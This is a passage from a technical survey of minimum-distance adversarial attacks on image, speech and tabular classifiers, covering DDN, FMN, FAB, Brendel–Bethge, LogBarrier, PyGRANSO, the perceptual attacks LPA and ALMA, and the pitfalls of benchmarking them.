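DDN can use cross-entropy despite the problems described earlier. An untargeted attack on a confident network starts with a tiny gradient, but DDN rescales every gradient to the same length unless it has been rounded to zero. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, which would let it dominate a weighted sum, but this does no harm in DDN because the radius depends only on the predicted label.

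### FMN: from a sphere to a ball

Rescaling works well for L2 but not for sparse perturbations, because multiplying a perturbation by a nonzero constant never sets a nonzero coordinate to zero and so can't lower the L0 norm. The FMN attack, from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021), therefore projects the perturbation onto a ball instead, which changes it only if its norm exceeds the radius. For example, projecting (0.3, 0.4) onto an L∞ ball of radius 0.25 gives (0.25, 0.25), and projecting it onto an L1 ball of radius 0.5 gives (0.2, 0.3). For L0, the radius is a number of coordinates, and FMN keeps that many of the largest changes, so a radius of 1 gives (0, 0.4).

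The ball also lets an attack shrink its perturbation. In an earlier example, the network predicted the target only if the attack raised a black pixel by between 0.3 and 0.5. DDN would start by raising the pixel to its maximum of 1, where the attack fails. The gradient then points back toward the target region, but DDN enlarges the sphere after a failure, which forces the pixel back up. With a ball, the attack could follow the gradient and lower the pixel.

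FMN also doesn't need a starting radius. Until its first success, it sets the radius to

ε = ‖δ‖_p + g/‖∇g‖_q,

where g is the logit margin and the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm: L2 for L2, L1 for L∞, and L∞ for L1. The second term is the distance to the boundary if the margin is linear. For the two-pixel classifier, the first estimate is exact in each norm: 2/5 = 0.4 for L2, 2/7 ≈ 0.286 for L∞ and 2/4 = 0.5 for L1.

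Because the estimate is exact, a perturbation of this radius in the best direction makes the margin zero, but the algorithm counts a success only if the margin is negative. The next estimate adds nothing to the radius, so in exact arithmetic the attack would stay at zero margin and never store an adversarial example. On a real network, curvature or rounding can move the margin away from zero, but a small overshoot like DeepFool's would be safer.

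After the first success, FMN multiplies the radius by 1 + γ or 1 − γ, as DDN does. When it reduces the radius, it also caps it at the smallest successful distance so far. FMN decreases γ along a cosine curve, which shrinks the swings around the boundary. For example, if γ starts at 0.05 and ends near zero, it is about 0.025 halfway through the run. The gradient step uses the margin instead of cross-entropy, and its size also decreases along a cosine curve.

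Pintor and colleagues also allow the attack to start from a misclassified image. A ten-step binary search between that image and the clean one finds a point near the boundary, and the attack continues from there. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's hyperparameters, describes a version that starts at the clean image with an infinite radius, so the radius does not limit the perturbation at first.

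### APGD-min: a moving radius inside auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD) is a form of projected gradient descent that uses momentum and sets its own step size. It works at a fixed radius, but in 2026 Scionis and colleagues adapted it to change the radius during a single run. Their version, APGD-min, takes its first radius from the same linear estimate as FMN. It shrinks the radius toward the best distance so far after a success and expands the radius after a failure. The rate of change decays along a cosine curve.

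A step size that suits one radius may be too large for a smaller one, so APGD-min scales the step size in proportion to the radius. At certain checkpoints, it also halves the step size and returns to the best adversarial example. For L2 and L∞, the rest of auto-PGD stays the same. For L1, APGD-min keeps auto-PGD's sparse steps, which have no momentum, and projects exactly onto the part of the L1 ball inside the box.

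These attacks still need a surrogate loss to set the direction of each step. Scionis and colleagues run APGD-min with both cross-entropy and the difference-of-logits ratio, and include both versions in their recommended sets of attacks.

### DeepFool and FAB: projecting onto a linearised boundary

DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, moves the image to the nearest point on the approximate boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that with two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where the margin is zero. With more classes, the attack computes the distance to the approximate boundary with each other class and moves toward the nearest one. That distance determines the step size, so there is no penalty weight or radius to set.

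However, DeepFool projects onto the boundary point nearest the current image, not the clean one. Suppose earlier steps have taken the attack to (0.3, 0) on the two-pixel classifier, where the margin is 1.1. DeepFool projects this point onto the boundary at (0.432, 0.176) and stops there, at a distance of 0.466 from the clean image. Projecting the clean image itself would have given (0.24, 0.32), at a distance of 0.4.

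The fast adaptive boundary attack, FAB, uses both projections. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, combine them in a weighted average:

(1 − α) · (projection of the current image) + α · (projection of the clean image).

Let a be the distance from the current image to the linearised boundary and b the distance from the clean image. Then α is a/(a + b), up to a fixed maximum. When the current image is close to the boundary, α is small, because the linear approximation is accurate there but may be poor near the clean image. FAB also moves slightly beyond the projected points to help cross the true boundary. Whenever FAB reaches an adversarial example, it stores the example and moves 10% of the way back toward the clean image.

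With a maximum α of 0.1 and no overshoot, FAB goes from (0.3, 0) to a boundary point at distance 0.455. It then moves back, projects again and reaches the boundary at distance 0.437. If ties count as successes, the fifth crossing is at 0.412 and the tenth at 0.402.

Croce and Hein tested these changes on an MNIST network adversarially trained for L∞. Averaging the projections improved on DeepFool even without the backward step. With the backward step included, the attack was stronger when the maximum α was 0.1 than when α was 0, so both parts contribute to the improvement.

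FAB also treats the box constraint exactly. In the earlier variant where the second pixel starts at 0.8, DeepFool would project to (0.24, 0.32) and clip this to (0.24, 0.2), which leaves a margin of 0.48. FAB finds the nearest point that is both on the linearised boundary and inside the box, (0.4, 0.2), in one step. For L1, L2 and L∞, this projection takes about as much computation as sorting the pixels. If the linearised boundary doesn't pass through the box, FAB moves to the corner of the box closest to the boundary.

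After its last iteration, FAB searches the line between its best adversarial example and the clean image, using three more forward passes. (The printed formula adds two logit differences in the denominator where it should subtract one from the other, so it can move the point outward.)

Multiplying all logits by a positive constant changes the margin and its gradient by the same factor, so the factor cancels in every projection. FAB therefore returns the same result on the original and rescaled networks, as Croce and Hein prove. They count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration. But choosing the nearest rival class requires a gradient for every class, and ordinary backpropagation computes these one at a time, so an iteration on a network with 1,000 classes can take far more computation than that.

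### Brendel–Bethge: following the boundary inward

In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) start the Brendel–Bethge attack from the test image nearest to the clean one that the network assigns to another class, or to the target class in a targeted attack. A binary search of up to ten steps between this image and the clean one locates the boundary. The attack then follows the boundary toward the clean image. It stays near the boundary partly because gradients are most likely to be reliable there, even if the defence has made them useless around the clean image.

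Each step solves a small optimisation problem. It minimises the distance from the new point to the clean image, subject to three conditions:

- The new point lies on the linearised boundary.
- It is a valid image.
- The step is no longer than a set limit, which defines the trust region where the linear approximation should hold.

On the two-pixel classifier, the attack might begin at (0.5, 0.125), on the boundary at a distance of 0.515. The attack's only hyperparameter is the maximum step length. If this is 0.1, the next distances are 0.459, 0.419, 0.401 and 0.400. A shorter maximum would need more steps, while a longer one could lead the attack away from a curved boundary.

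General-purpose solvers were too slow and numerically unstable for these small problems, so Brendel and colleagues derived special algorithms for L0, L1, L2 and L∞ from the dual problem, whose unknowns are Lagrange multipliers. The attack has no penalty weight to tune, but it still computes multipliers at every step.

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) also treats the boundary as a surface to move along. Its boundary projection attack first reaches the boundary quickly, then moves along it to reduce the distance from the original input. This gives more control over the trade-off between speed and distance.

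### LogBarrier: staying on the misclassified side

Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman (2019), in *The LogBarrier Adversarial Attack*, minimise the distance plus −t · log(−g), the log barrier from the earlier comparison of relaxations, and lower the barrier weight t in stages. The barrier is undefined while the classifier labels the image correctly, so the attack can't start from the clean image. It could start from another natural image, but Finlay and colleagues found that adding noise to the clean image gives a closer starting point. They add random noise to the clean image, 1% stronger on each attempt, until the label changes.

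The attack then takes gradient steps at a fixed t. If a step leads back to the correct class, the attack repeatedly halves the distance to the previous image until the new image is misclassified. This always works because the previous image was misclassified. When the image stops moving or the step limit is reached, the attack multiplies t by 0.75 and continues from the same point.

The default L2 settings start with t = 0.1 and allow 15 stages of up to 200 steps each. On the two-pixel classifier, the minimiser is at a distance of 0.5 for the first t and 0.402 for the last. The L∞ defaults allow 25 stages of up to 1,000 gradient steps each.

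The barrier weight t is easier to choose than a hinge weight. The attacker doesn't have to find one correct value, since t falls on a fixed schedule and every stage ends with an adversarial example. The choice of t also doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all logits by 100 only adds a constant, log 100, to the logarithm, so the gradient stays the same. Changing the units of distance would still require a different t.

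For L∞, LogBarrier replaces the largest change with an average of all the absolute changes, weighted by exp(α|δᵢ|). Every pixel then has a gradient, unlike with the true L∞ norm. For changes of 0.24 and 0.32, the average is 0.295 with α = 10 and almost exactly 0.32 with α = 100.

### PyGRANSO with constraint folding

PyGRANSO is the PyTorch solver mentioned in the section on multiplier updates as an alternative to simple gradient rules. Liang and colleagues found that applying it directly to an attack could be slow and give poor solutions. One reason is that its quadratic subproblems become harder as the number of constraints grows, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, each with a lower and an upper limit.

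Constraint folding combines multiple constraints into one. It rewrites each inequality cᵢ ≤ 0 as max(cᵢ, 0) ≤ 0 and each equality hⱼ = 0 as |hⱼ| ≤ 0, then collects these violations in a vector and requires its L2 norm to be at most zero. For example, if pixel values must lie in [0, 1] and the only violations come from two pixels with values of 1.03 and −0.04, the folded violation is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The norm is zero only if every violation is zero, so folding doesn't change the set of valid solutions.

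The folded constraint has a kink at zero, which PyGRANSO can handle because it requires functions to be differentiable only almost everywhere. Squaring the norm would remove the kink but make the slope zero at the edge of the feasible set, the same defect the quadratic penalty has.

For L∞, minimising the largest change directly would update only a few pixels at a time. Liang and colleagues instead minimise a bound s, with the constraint that no pixel changes by more than s, and fold these constraints too. For L1, they give every pixel its own bound and minimise the sum of the bounds.

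The solver stops when the total constraint violation and the stationarity measure are both below a tolerance, which is 0.01 in most of the experiments. At a stationary point, no small feasible movement would reduce the distance to first order. If the run reaches its iteration limit first, the user can decide from these two values whether to continue.

The tolerance also applies to the misclassification constraint. On the two-pixel classifier, a solution with a margin of 0.005 could pass the test at a distance of 0.399, even though the network still classifies it correctly. The user therefore has to check the label.

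For the minimum-distance problem, Liang and colleagues start from ten random points, run each for 50 iterations on CIFAR-10, and continue with the most promising for up to 4,000. On average, this took less time than FAB with its default five restarts, except for L∞ on CIFAR-10. On the fixed-budget problem, the solver was about ten times slower than auto-PGD. Liang and colleagues recommend it for evaluations where reliability matters more than speed, and consider it less suitable for adversarial training.

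PyGRANSO also has a weight. It uses a penalty function to find a search direction, and a procedure called steering reduces the weight on the distance when the solver needs to make more progress toward feasibility. Steering can't increase this weight, so a distance that starts too small compared with the violations has little effect. For L∞, Liang and colleagues therefore multiply the distance by the square root of the number of coordinates, about 55 for CIFAR-10. Without this factor, one run stopped after about 25 iterations at a much larger distance than with it. The factor is a hand-chosen weight, although the same rule sets it for every image.

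### What each method requires

| Attack | Main operation | Needs a misclassified start? | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | Rescaling to a sphere | No | L2 |
| FMN | Projection onto a ball | No, but can use one | L0, L1, L2, L∞ |
| APGD-min | Projection onto a ball | No | L1, L2, L∞ |
| DeepFool | Projection onto a linearised boundary | No | Lp norms |
| FAB | The same, within the box | No | L1, L2, L∞ |
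| Brendel–Bethge | Trust-region step along a linearised boundary | Yes | L0, L1, L2, L∞ |
| LogBarrier | Gradient step on distance and barrier | Yes | L2, smoothed L∞ |
| PyGRANSO with folding | Quadratic subproblem and line search | No | Any distance differentiable almost everywhere |

The projections limit the choice of distance most, because projecting a perturbation onto a ball is easy for the norms in the table but has no formula for most other distances. LogBarrier and PyGRANSO avoid this problem because they need only a gradient of the distance. Finlay and colleagues tested LogBarrier only on L2 and L∞, while Liang and colleagues also used PyGRANSO with unusual norms such as L1.5 and L8.

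In ordinary image classification, a misclassified starting point is usually easy to find because the test set contains images of other classes. But it can lie near a part of the decision boundary that is far from the original image, and the attack may then follow that part to a local minimum. Both attacks that need a misclassified starting point can be rerun from different ones.

### Budgets and prices

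A radius and a multiplier both rise after a failure and fall after a success. PDGD adjusts its penalty weight by a percentage at each step, much as DDN adjusts its radius. But a radius limits the distance, whereas a multiplier sets how heavily the attack penalizes an input for remaining correctly classified.

The next projection enforces any change to the perturbation budget, whereas changing a penalty weight only alters the gradient, and the perturbation takes several steps to respond. Because of this delay, the perturbation in the earlier run with plain multiplier updates reached 0.64 before it turned back. In the example above, DDN's radius stays within 5% of 0.4 once it has reached the boundary.

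The right perturbation budget is also easier to guess than the right penalty weight. The budget should equal the minimum distance d*, whereas the weight also depends on how steeply the margin falls at the boundary, and therefore on the scale of the logits.

On a non-convex problem, limiting the perturbation's size can work where no multiplier does. With D = δ² and g = 1 − δ⁴, no multiplier made the solution δ = 1 a minimiser of the Lagrangian. But every radius below 1 fails and every radius from 1 to 2 can succeed, so an attack that adapts the radius approaches 1 once it has left the clean image, where the gradient is zero.

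Still, an attack can fail even when its budget is large enough. At (0.5, 0) on the two-pixel classifier, the radius of 0.5 is more than enough, and the attack fails only because the perturbation points in the wrong direction. DDN enlarges the radius anyway and has to shrink it later. If the perturbation never turns in the right direction, the attack settles at too large a distance, as a penalty attack can even with a perfectly chosen weight.

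The multiplier is still a property of the problem, and some of these attacks compute it as they run. In the last Brendel–Bethge step of the example, the length limit has no effect, and the multiplier for the boundary condition, with squared distance, is 0.16. In LogBarrier, t divided by the margin's distance from zero approaches the same value. DDN and FMN never compute the multiplier, but it can be calculated from their final perturbation with the earlier formula, 2d*/‖∇g(δ*)‖. A Carlini–Wagner attack has to find a weight at least this large before it can succeed reliably, whereas a radius attack can run without knowing the multiplier.

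## Perceptual distances and several constraints at once

Distances that follow human perception more closely than the Lp norms have no simple projection, and neither do many rules that link several features of an input. Most attacks under these constraints therefore go back to penalties, which again need a weight.

### Distances without a cheap projection

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images through the internal activations of a neural network. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) first scale the vector of channel activations at each position in a layer to length one. They then divide each layer's activations by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate. The LPIPS distance is the L2 distance between the resulting vectors for the two images.

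Suppose a layer has one position and two channels, and the clean image produces the activations (3, 4), which scale to (0.6, 0.8). Changing them to (4, 3) gives a distance of 0.28 in this layer, but changing them to (6, 8) gives a distance of zero because they still scale to (0.6, 0.8). Halving a perturbation therefore doesn't generally halve its LPIPS distance, and the images within a given distance need not form a convex set.

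An attack can still approximate the projection. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two methods. The first bisects the line between the perturbed image and the clean one ten times, which finds a point within the limit but not the nearest one. The second uses Newton's method and usually takes two or three steps. Their projected gradient attack, perceptual PGD, uses these projections. However, finding the best direction for a step of a given LPIPS length requires solving a linear system. Even with an approximate solution, each step takes seven backward passes before the projection, compared with one for ordinary projected gradient descent.

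CIEDE2000 measures how different two colours look. According to Rony and colleagues, people generally can't see a difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and notice larger ones at a glance. These thresholds apply to a pair of colours, not to the total an attack adds up over all the pixels of an image. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses the older, easier-to-compute CIELAB distance because the CIEDE2000 formula involves complicated nonconvex operations and isn't an Lp distance in any colour space.

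A penalty attack needs only the gradient of the distance, so it can use a perceptual one. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes how Zhao and colleagues used the CIEDE2000 color difference as the distance in the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their perturbations could have a larger Lp norm and still be imperceptible, which allowed higher confidence and better transfer to other models.

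### Penalising the distance instead of the error

Laidlaw and colleagues reverse the usual roles. They fix a limit ε on the distance, make the classification loss the objective and penalise any excess distance:

maximise −g(δ) − λ · max(0, D(δ) − ε).

Here g is the logit margin, so −g grows as the attack moves into the wrong class. The weight λ multiplies the distance, so raising it shrinks the perturbation, whereas raising c in the Carlini–Wagner objective usually enlarges it.

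For the two-pixel classifier with L2 distance and ε = 0.5, −g rises by 5 for each unit of distance along w. If λ is below 5, moving outward always improves the objective, so the perturbation grows until it reaches the box constraint. If λ is above 5, the best perturbation has length exactly 0.5. The threshold of 5 is the inverse of 0.2, the smallest c that worked with an unsquared distance, so it also depends on the scale of the logits.

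The resulting image is misclassified, but it is 25% farther away than necessary because the objective does not reward reducing the distance below ε. An attacker who wants the minimum distance has to search over ε as well as λ.

The objective can also keep improving after the attack has succeeded. Liang and colleagues found that this slowed their solver's progress toward the distance limit, so they capped −g at 0.01 and cross-entropy at log K, where K is the number of classes. When cross-entropy is above log K, the correct class has a probability below 1/K and can't be the prediction.

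In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.5, the cap makes every positive λ exact, because some misclassified points within the limit reach the cap without penalty. With ε = 0.3, no such point exists. Any λ below 5 gives a misclassified image at a distance of 0.402, which is outside the limit. With λ above 5, the attack stops at 0.3 and correctly reports a failure.

### The Lagrangian perceptual attack

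Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty attack, LPA, proceeds as follows:

1. Add a little random noise to the clean image and set λ to 0.01.
2. Compute the gradient of the penalised objective and rescale it to length one.
3. Make a small trial move in that direction to estimate how fast the LPIPS distance changes, then take a step of the desired LPIPS length. This length decays from about ε to ε/10 during the run.
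4. After the last step (the fortieth, in their evaluations), multiply λ by 10 if the image is outside the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been five runs, so λ can reach 100.
6. If the image is still outside the limit, project it back.

Unlike the Carlini–Wagner search, which adjusts c based on the label, this search adjusts λ based on the distance. It only raises λ, and in the printed algorithm each run starts where the last one ended. The final projection enforces the distance limit but may undo the misclassification, so the attacker has to check the label afterwards.

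Adversarial training needs a faster attack, so Fast-LPA does a single run and leaves out the projection. During the run, λ rises exponentially from 1 to 10 while the step length decays. This schedule is preset and is the same for every image, whether or not the attack is within the limit ε. An adaptive multiplier would instead keep rising for as long as the distance exceeded ε.

The schedule can leave the attack outside the ε bound. Suppose the loss rises by 3 for each unit of LPIPS distance, and the attack moves along a straight line in ten steps. The scheduled λ doesn't exceed 3 until the fifth step, when the attack is already at 2.32ε. The remaining steps move inward but are too short to bring it back within the bound, and it ends at 1.17ε. If the loss rose by more than 10 per unit, the attack would never turn back.

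Liang and colleagues measured how often this matters by running four attacks with ε = 0.5 on the ImageNet-100 validation set, against a network trained to resist perceptual attacks. In the table, a valid success is an image that is misclassified and within the limit.

| Attack | Outside the limit, cross-entropy | Valid successes, cross-entropy | Outside the limit, margin | Valid successes, margin |
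|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 73.8% | 3.5% | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| LPA | 0% | 80.5% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Perceptual PGD | 5.4% | 25.5% | 0% | 38.5% |
| PyGRANSO with folding | 0.6% | 93.6% | 0% | 100% |

PyGRANSO, the general-purpose solver from the previous section, found a valid adversarial example for every image, so the other attacks' failures can't be due to the network's robustness. Perceptual PGD with the margin loss always respected the limit but succeeded on fewer than half of the images. Laidlaw and colleagues report a similar gap between the projection attack and the penalty attack. Their most robust ImageNet-100 network kept 29.2% accuracy against perceptual PGD but only 2.4% against LPA.

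They warn that Fast-LPA is unsuitable for evaluation, but its overshoot seems to help in training. When they added a projection to the training attack, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against a combination of four other attacks dropped from 21.9% to 5.8%. Their explanation is that attacks without a projection train the network on larger perturbations than ε suggests. Keeping λ constant lowered the accuracy to 8.1%, but keeping both λ and the step length constant gave 19.6%, so the benefit of increasing λ depends on the shrinking steps.

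A small LPIPS distance doesn't guarantee that people will miss the change. Laidlaw and colleagues showed participants pairs of images and asked whether the two were the same. The share of pairs participants called different correlated strongly with LPIPS distance (r = 0.94). But with the same distance limit of 0.5, participants noticed 27% of LPA's perturbations and 9% of perceptual PGD's. Perceptual PGD may simply use less of the allowed distance, or LPA may find changes that are more visible than their LPIPS distance suggests.

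### Colour distance and alternating steps

An attack can also alternate between two kinds of step, increasing the classification loss while the classifier is right and reducing the distance when it is wrong. PerC-AL, an attack designed for CIEDE2000, does this and so needs no penalty weight.

The two step sizes partly replace the weight. If an attack on the two-pixel classifier moves out by 0.05 after a failure and back by 0.02 after a success, it ends up oscillating between 0.39 and 0.45, and its closest success is at 0.41. Smaller steps would bring it closer to the minimum of 0.4 but take longer.

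*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) reports a colour distance on ImageNet of 90.6 for PerC-AL and 152.5 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, at nearly equal success rates. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of alternation, because the standard Carlini–Wagner attack minimises L2 distance rather than colour distance.

Rony and colleagues made a more direct comparison when they tested ALMA, their augmented Lagrangian attack. Their baseline was a Carlini–Wagner attack with CIEDE2000 or LPIPS in place of the L2 distance, run up to nine times for 1,000 steps each. The table shows the geometric mean of the median distances across three networks per dataset. All the attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of images.

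| Distance | Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIEDE2000 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 1.39 | about 6,700 and 5,600 |
| | PerC-AL | 2.72 | 3.42 | 1,000 |
| | ALMA, short run | 1.09 | 0.75 | 100 |
| | ALMA, long run | 0.78 | 0.63 | 1,000 |
| LPIPS × 100 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.47 | 2.07 | about 6,700 and 4,900 |
| | LPA, with a search over ε | 5.39 | 5.79 | about 1,100 and 1,200 |
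| | ALMA, short run | 2.47 | 1.59 | 100 |
| | ALMA, long run | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1,000 |

For the colour distance, ALMA's long run beat the Carlini–Wagner baseline on both datasets with less than a fifth of the gradients. On ImageNet, even its short run was clearly better. For LPIPS, the baseline found smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet its median was 83% larger than that of ALMA's long run. Rony and colleagues write that the baseline was on par or better for LPIPS on both datasets, but their ImageNet figures contradict this.

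PerC-AL's poor result may have another cause. Rony and colleagues found errors in its original implementation of CIEDE2000 that produced wrong values and wrong gradients, and confirmed them by running that implementation and their own on the formula's published test values. PerC-AL had therefore been minimising a somewhat different distance from the one in the table, so the comparison can't show whether alternation is worse than a penalty.

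### Speech recognition

In an attack on speech recognition, the attacker adds a quiet sound to a recording so that the model transcribes it as a phrase the attacker chose. Carlini and Wagner extended their approach to this task in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). They measured the added sound in decibels relative to the original recording, so −20 dB means a tenth of the original's amplitude and −40 dB means a hundredth. They tested the attack on 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection.

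A limit on peak amplitude is easy to enforce by clipping the waveform. The transcription is harder to handle, because a model such as DeepSpeech gives a probability for each character in every short frame of the recording, and the target phrase doesn't specify which frames belong to which letter. Attacks therefore use the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which adds up the probabilities of all possible alignments between the phrase and the frames. If a dash stands for a frame without a letter, the word "hi" has five alignments in three frames: hhi, hii, h-i, -hi and hi-.

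The attacker can again choose which term to penalise. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) minimises the CTC loss within a fixed L2 limit, while the survey *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023) describes Carlini and Wagner's problem as minimising the loudness of the perturbation. An attack can also combine the two forms by minimising the squared distance plus c times the CTC loss, clipping the waveform to a loudness limit, and lowering that limit after each success, much as the L∞ attack on images lowers its threshold τ.

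The CTC loss doesn't reliably indicate whether the attack has succeeded. Suppose the target phrase has an alignment over 50 frames, and the model gives the right character a probability of 0.9 in every frame. Counting only this alignment, the loss is 5.3, yet a decoder that picks the most likely character in each frame transcribes the phrase correctly. If the probability is 0.99 in 49 frames but only 0.4 in the last, where a wrong letter has 0.6, the loss is just 1.4 and the transcription is wrong. This loss is a sum over frames, so it can be low even when one frame is still wrong. To address this, an attack can give each character its own weight and raise that weight only while the character is wrong.

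Loudness is also a crude measure of audibility, because a loud sound can mask a quieter one at a nearby frequency. A closer measure estimates, for each moment and frequency, the level below which the original recording hides any added sound. The attack can then penalise only the excess:

CTC loss + α · Σ max(0, level of δ − masking threshold),

where the sum runs over moments and frequencies. An adaptive α should rise when the model transcribes the target phrase, to make the sound less audible, and fall when it doesn't. This is the opposite of the rule for c, since α is on the perceptual term.

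Carlini and Wagner assume that the recording reaches the model directly. According to the CAPTCHA survey, their attack doesn't work over the air because the perturbation has to arrive intact, but a later attack produced imperceptible examples that do. Playback adds constraints because the model must still transcribe the target phrase in rooms with different acoustics.

### One multiplier per constraint

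With several constraints g₁ ≤ 0 to g_m ≤ 0, the Lagrangian has a multiplier for each:

D(δ) + λ₁g₁(δ) + … + λ_m g_m(δ), with every λⱼ ≥ 0.

The update λⱼ ← max(0, λⱼ + ηⱼgⱼ) adjusts each multiplier according to its own constraint. If a constraint holds strictly at the solution (gⱼ < 0), its multiplier is zero.

Suppose the two inputs of the linear classifier are columns in a table of bank customers: the total number of accounts and the number of closed accounts, on the same scale and both at 0.5. A customer can't have more closed accounts than accounts. A perturbation therefore has to satisfy two constraints:

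g₁ = 2 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂ ≤ 0 (misclassification),

g₂ = δ₂ − δ₁ ≤ 0 (the rule).

The table compares three ways of minimising the squared L2 distance. A positive value of g₁ or g₂ means the perturbation violates the corresponding constraint.

| Method | Perturbation | g₁ | g₂ | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rule | (0.24, 0.32) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.400 |
| One multiplier for g₁ + g₂ | (0.32, 0.24) | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.400 |
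| One multiplier for each | (0.286, 0.286) | 0 | 0 | 0.404 |

With a single multiplier for the sum, the attack settles where g₁ + g₂ = 0. There it satisfies the rule with 0.08 to spare, which cancels out a classification margin of 0.08. The multiplier therefore stops changing even though the classifier is still right and the attack has failed.

Hinges prevent this cancellation, because satisfying one constraint with room to spare does not offset a violation of the other. But a common weight for two hinges must exceed the larger of their multipliers, which are 0.163 for misclassification and 0.082 for the rule in this example. With a weight of 0.1, the minimiser is (0.175, 0.175), which obeys the rule but is correctly classified. If the logits are ten times larger, misclassification needs a weight of only 0.016, while the rule still needs 0.082. A common weight of 0.05 then gives a misclassified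 record that breaks the rule by 0.03, and a search that checks only the label would accept it. A very large common weight satisfies both constraints in principle, but it makes the steeper penalty dominate the descent.

Separate multipliers correct the imbalance. If both start at 0.16, the value at which the summed version settled, λ₁ rises to 0.163 and λ₂ falls to 0.082. If the attack solves for δ exactly at each step and uses η = 0.04 for both, each update roughly halves the error in λ₁ but shrinks the error in λ₂ by only about 4%. Constraints on different scales therefore benefit from different step sizes.

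An attack can alternate between constraints, projecting at each step onto whichever one is violated. Starting from (0.24, 0.32), projecting onto the rule gives (0.28, 0.28), where the margin is 0.04. Projecting onto the decision boundary then gives (0.2848, 0.2864), which breaks the rule by only 0.0016, and further rounds approach the solution. But alternation can stop too early. From (0.32, 0.24), a single projection onto the decision boundary satisfies both constraints at a distance of 0.415, so the attack stops there, although a closer valid example exists at 0.404.

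### Rules in tabular data

Real tables combine many kinds of rules. Counts must be whole numbers, a category may occupy several columns, exactly one of which is 1, a total must equal the sum of its parts, and an attacker may be unable to change some columns. Rounding or freezing columns satisfies some rules individually but can break others. If two parts of 1.4 have a total of 2.8, rounding gives parts of 1 and 1 but a total of 3.

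An attack on such data therefore has to check the finished record against every rule before counting it as a success. Even with a single extra constraint, a count based on the label alone can be far off, as with Fast-LPA, where at least 41.6% of the images were outside the distance limit.

Invalid records also bias the robustness estimate downward, whereas a weak attack biases it upward. An invalid record may be closer to the original than any valid adversarial example, so its distance need not be an upper bound on the minimum distance to a valid one. In the table of bank customers, ignoring the rule lowers the reported distance by only 1%. But if the attacker couldn't raise the second column at all, no valid adversarial example would exist, because raising the first column to its limit of 1 would still leave a margin of 0.5. An attack that ignored this rule would still report a success at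 a distance of 0.4.

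## What comparisons show about success, distance and cost

Most papers that introduce an attack report that it beats earlier ones, but their results can rarely be combined into a ranking. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, give three reasons. Researchers choose different models and different measures of success, libraries contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and some attacks use far more computation than others.

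### Why a mean distance misleads

Papers often report the mean distance over the images on which an attack succeeded. This flatters an attack that fails on hard images, because its failures drop out of the average. Suppose two attacks run on the same five images, all of which the network classifies correctly before any perturbation:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean over successes |
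|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| Attack B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | fails | fails | 0.57 |

B's mean is 43% lower, but only because it leaves out the two hardest images. On the three images where both attacks succeed, A's mean is 0.53 and B's is 0.57.

The median has a similar problem. If a failure counts as an infinite distance, the median is 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, so B still looks better. An attack that fails on more than half of the images has an infinite median. Which attack has the higher success rate depends on the budget. At ε = 0.5, A succeeds on 40% of the images and B on 20%. At ε = 0.7, A still succeeds on 40%, but B succeeds on 60%. At ε = 1, both succeed on 60%.

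The robustness–perturbation curve includes every image. An image on which the attack fails stays correctly classified at every ε, so B's curve levels off at 40% because B fails on the last two images, while A's falls to zero at ε = 2.2. The curves also show that B is slightly ahead around ε = 0.7.

### Why cost is counted in passes

The number of iterations is a poor measure of how much computation an attack needs. In the MNIST experiments of Rony and colleagues, 100 iterations of DDN took 100 forward and 100 backward passes through the network. The same number of FAB iterations took 201 forward and 1,000 backward passes, since FAB needs a gradient for each of the ten classes. A Carlini–Wagner attack described as having 1,000 steps can take 9,000 forward and 9,000 backward passes, because it repeats the 1,000-step run for nine penalty weights.

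Rony and colleagues therefore count passes, which usually take orders of magnitude more computation than anything else in an attack. The number of passes also doesn't depend on the hardware or on how well optimised the code is.

An attack that makes fewer forward passes can take longer to run. In AttackBench's L1 tests on ImageNet, auto-PGD made 693 forward passes and took 1,086 seconds, while PDPGD made 999 and took 339 seconds. Cinà and colleagues attribute the difference to auto-PGD's original code and to the search over ε that turns it into a minimum-distance attack.

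### The 2021 ALMA benchmark

Rony and colleagues compared ALMA, their new attack, with other L2 attacks on four networks, using the whole MNIST test set. Averaged over the networks, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 40.19% of images, with about 8,600 forward passes and as many backward passes per image. Increasing the budget tenfold raised this to 40.20%. ALMA succeeded on every image with 1,000 passes of each kind.

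However, the 40% figure does not describe any of the four networks. The table shows the success rate and median distance for each. TRADES is a form of adversarial training, used here for L∞, and CROWN-IBP is a training method designed to make robustness provable.

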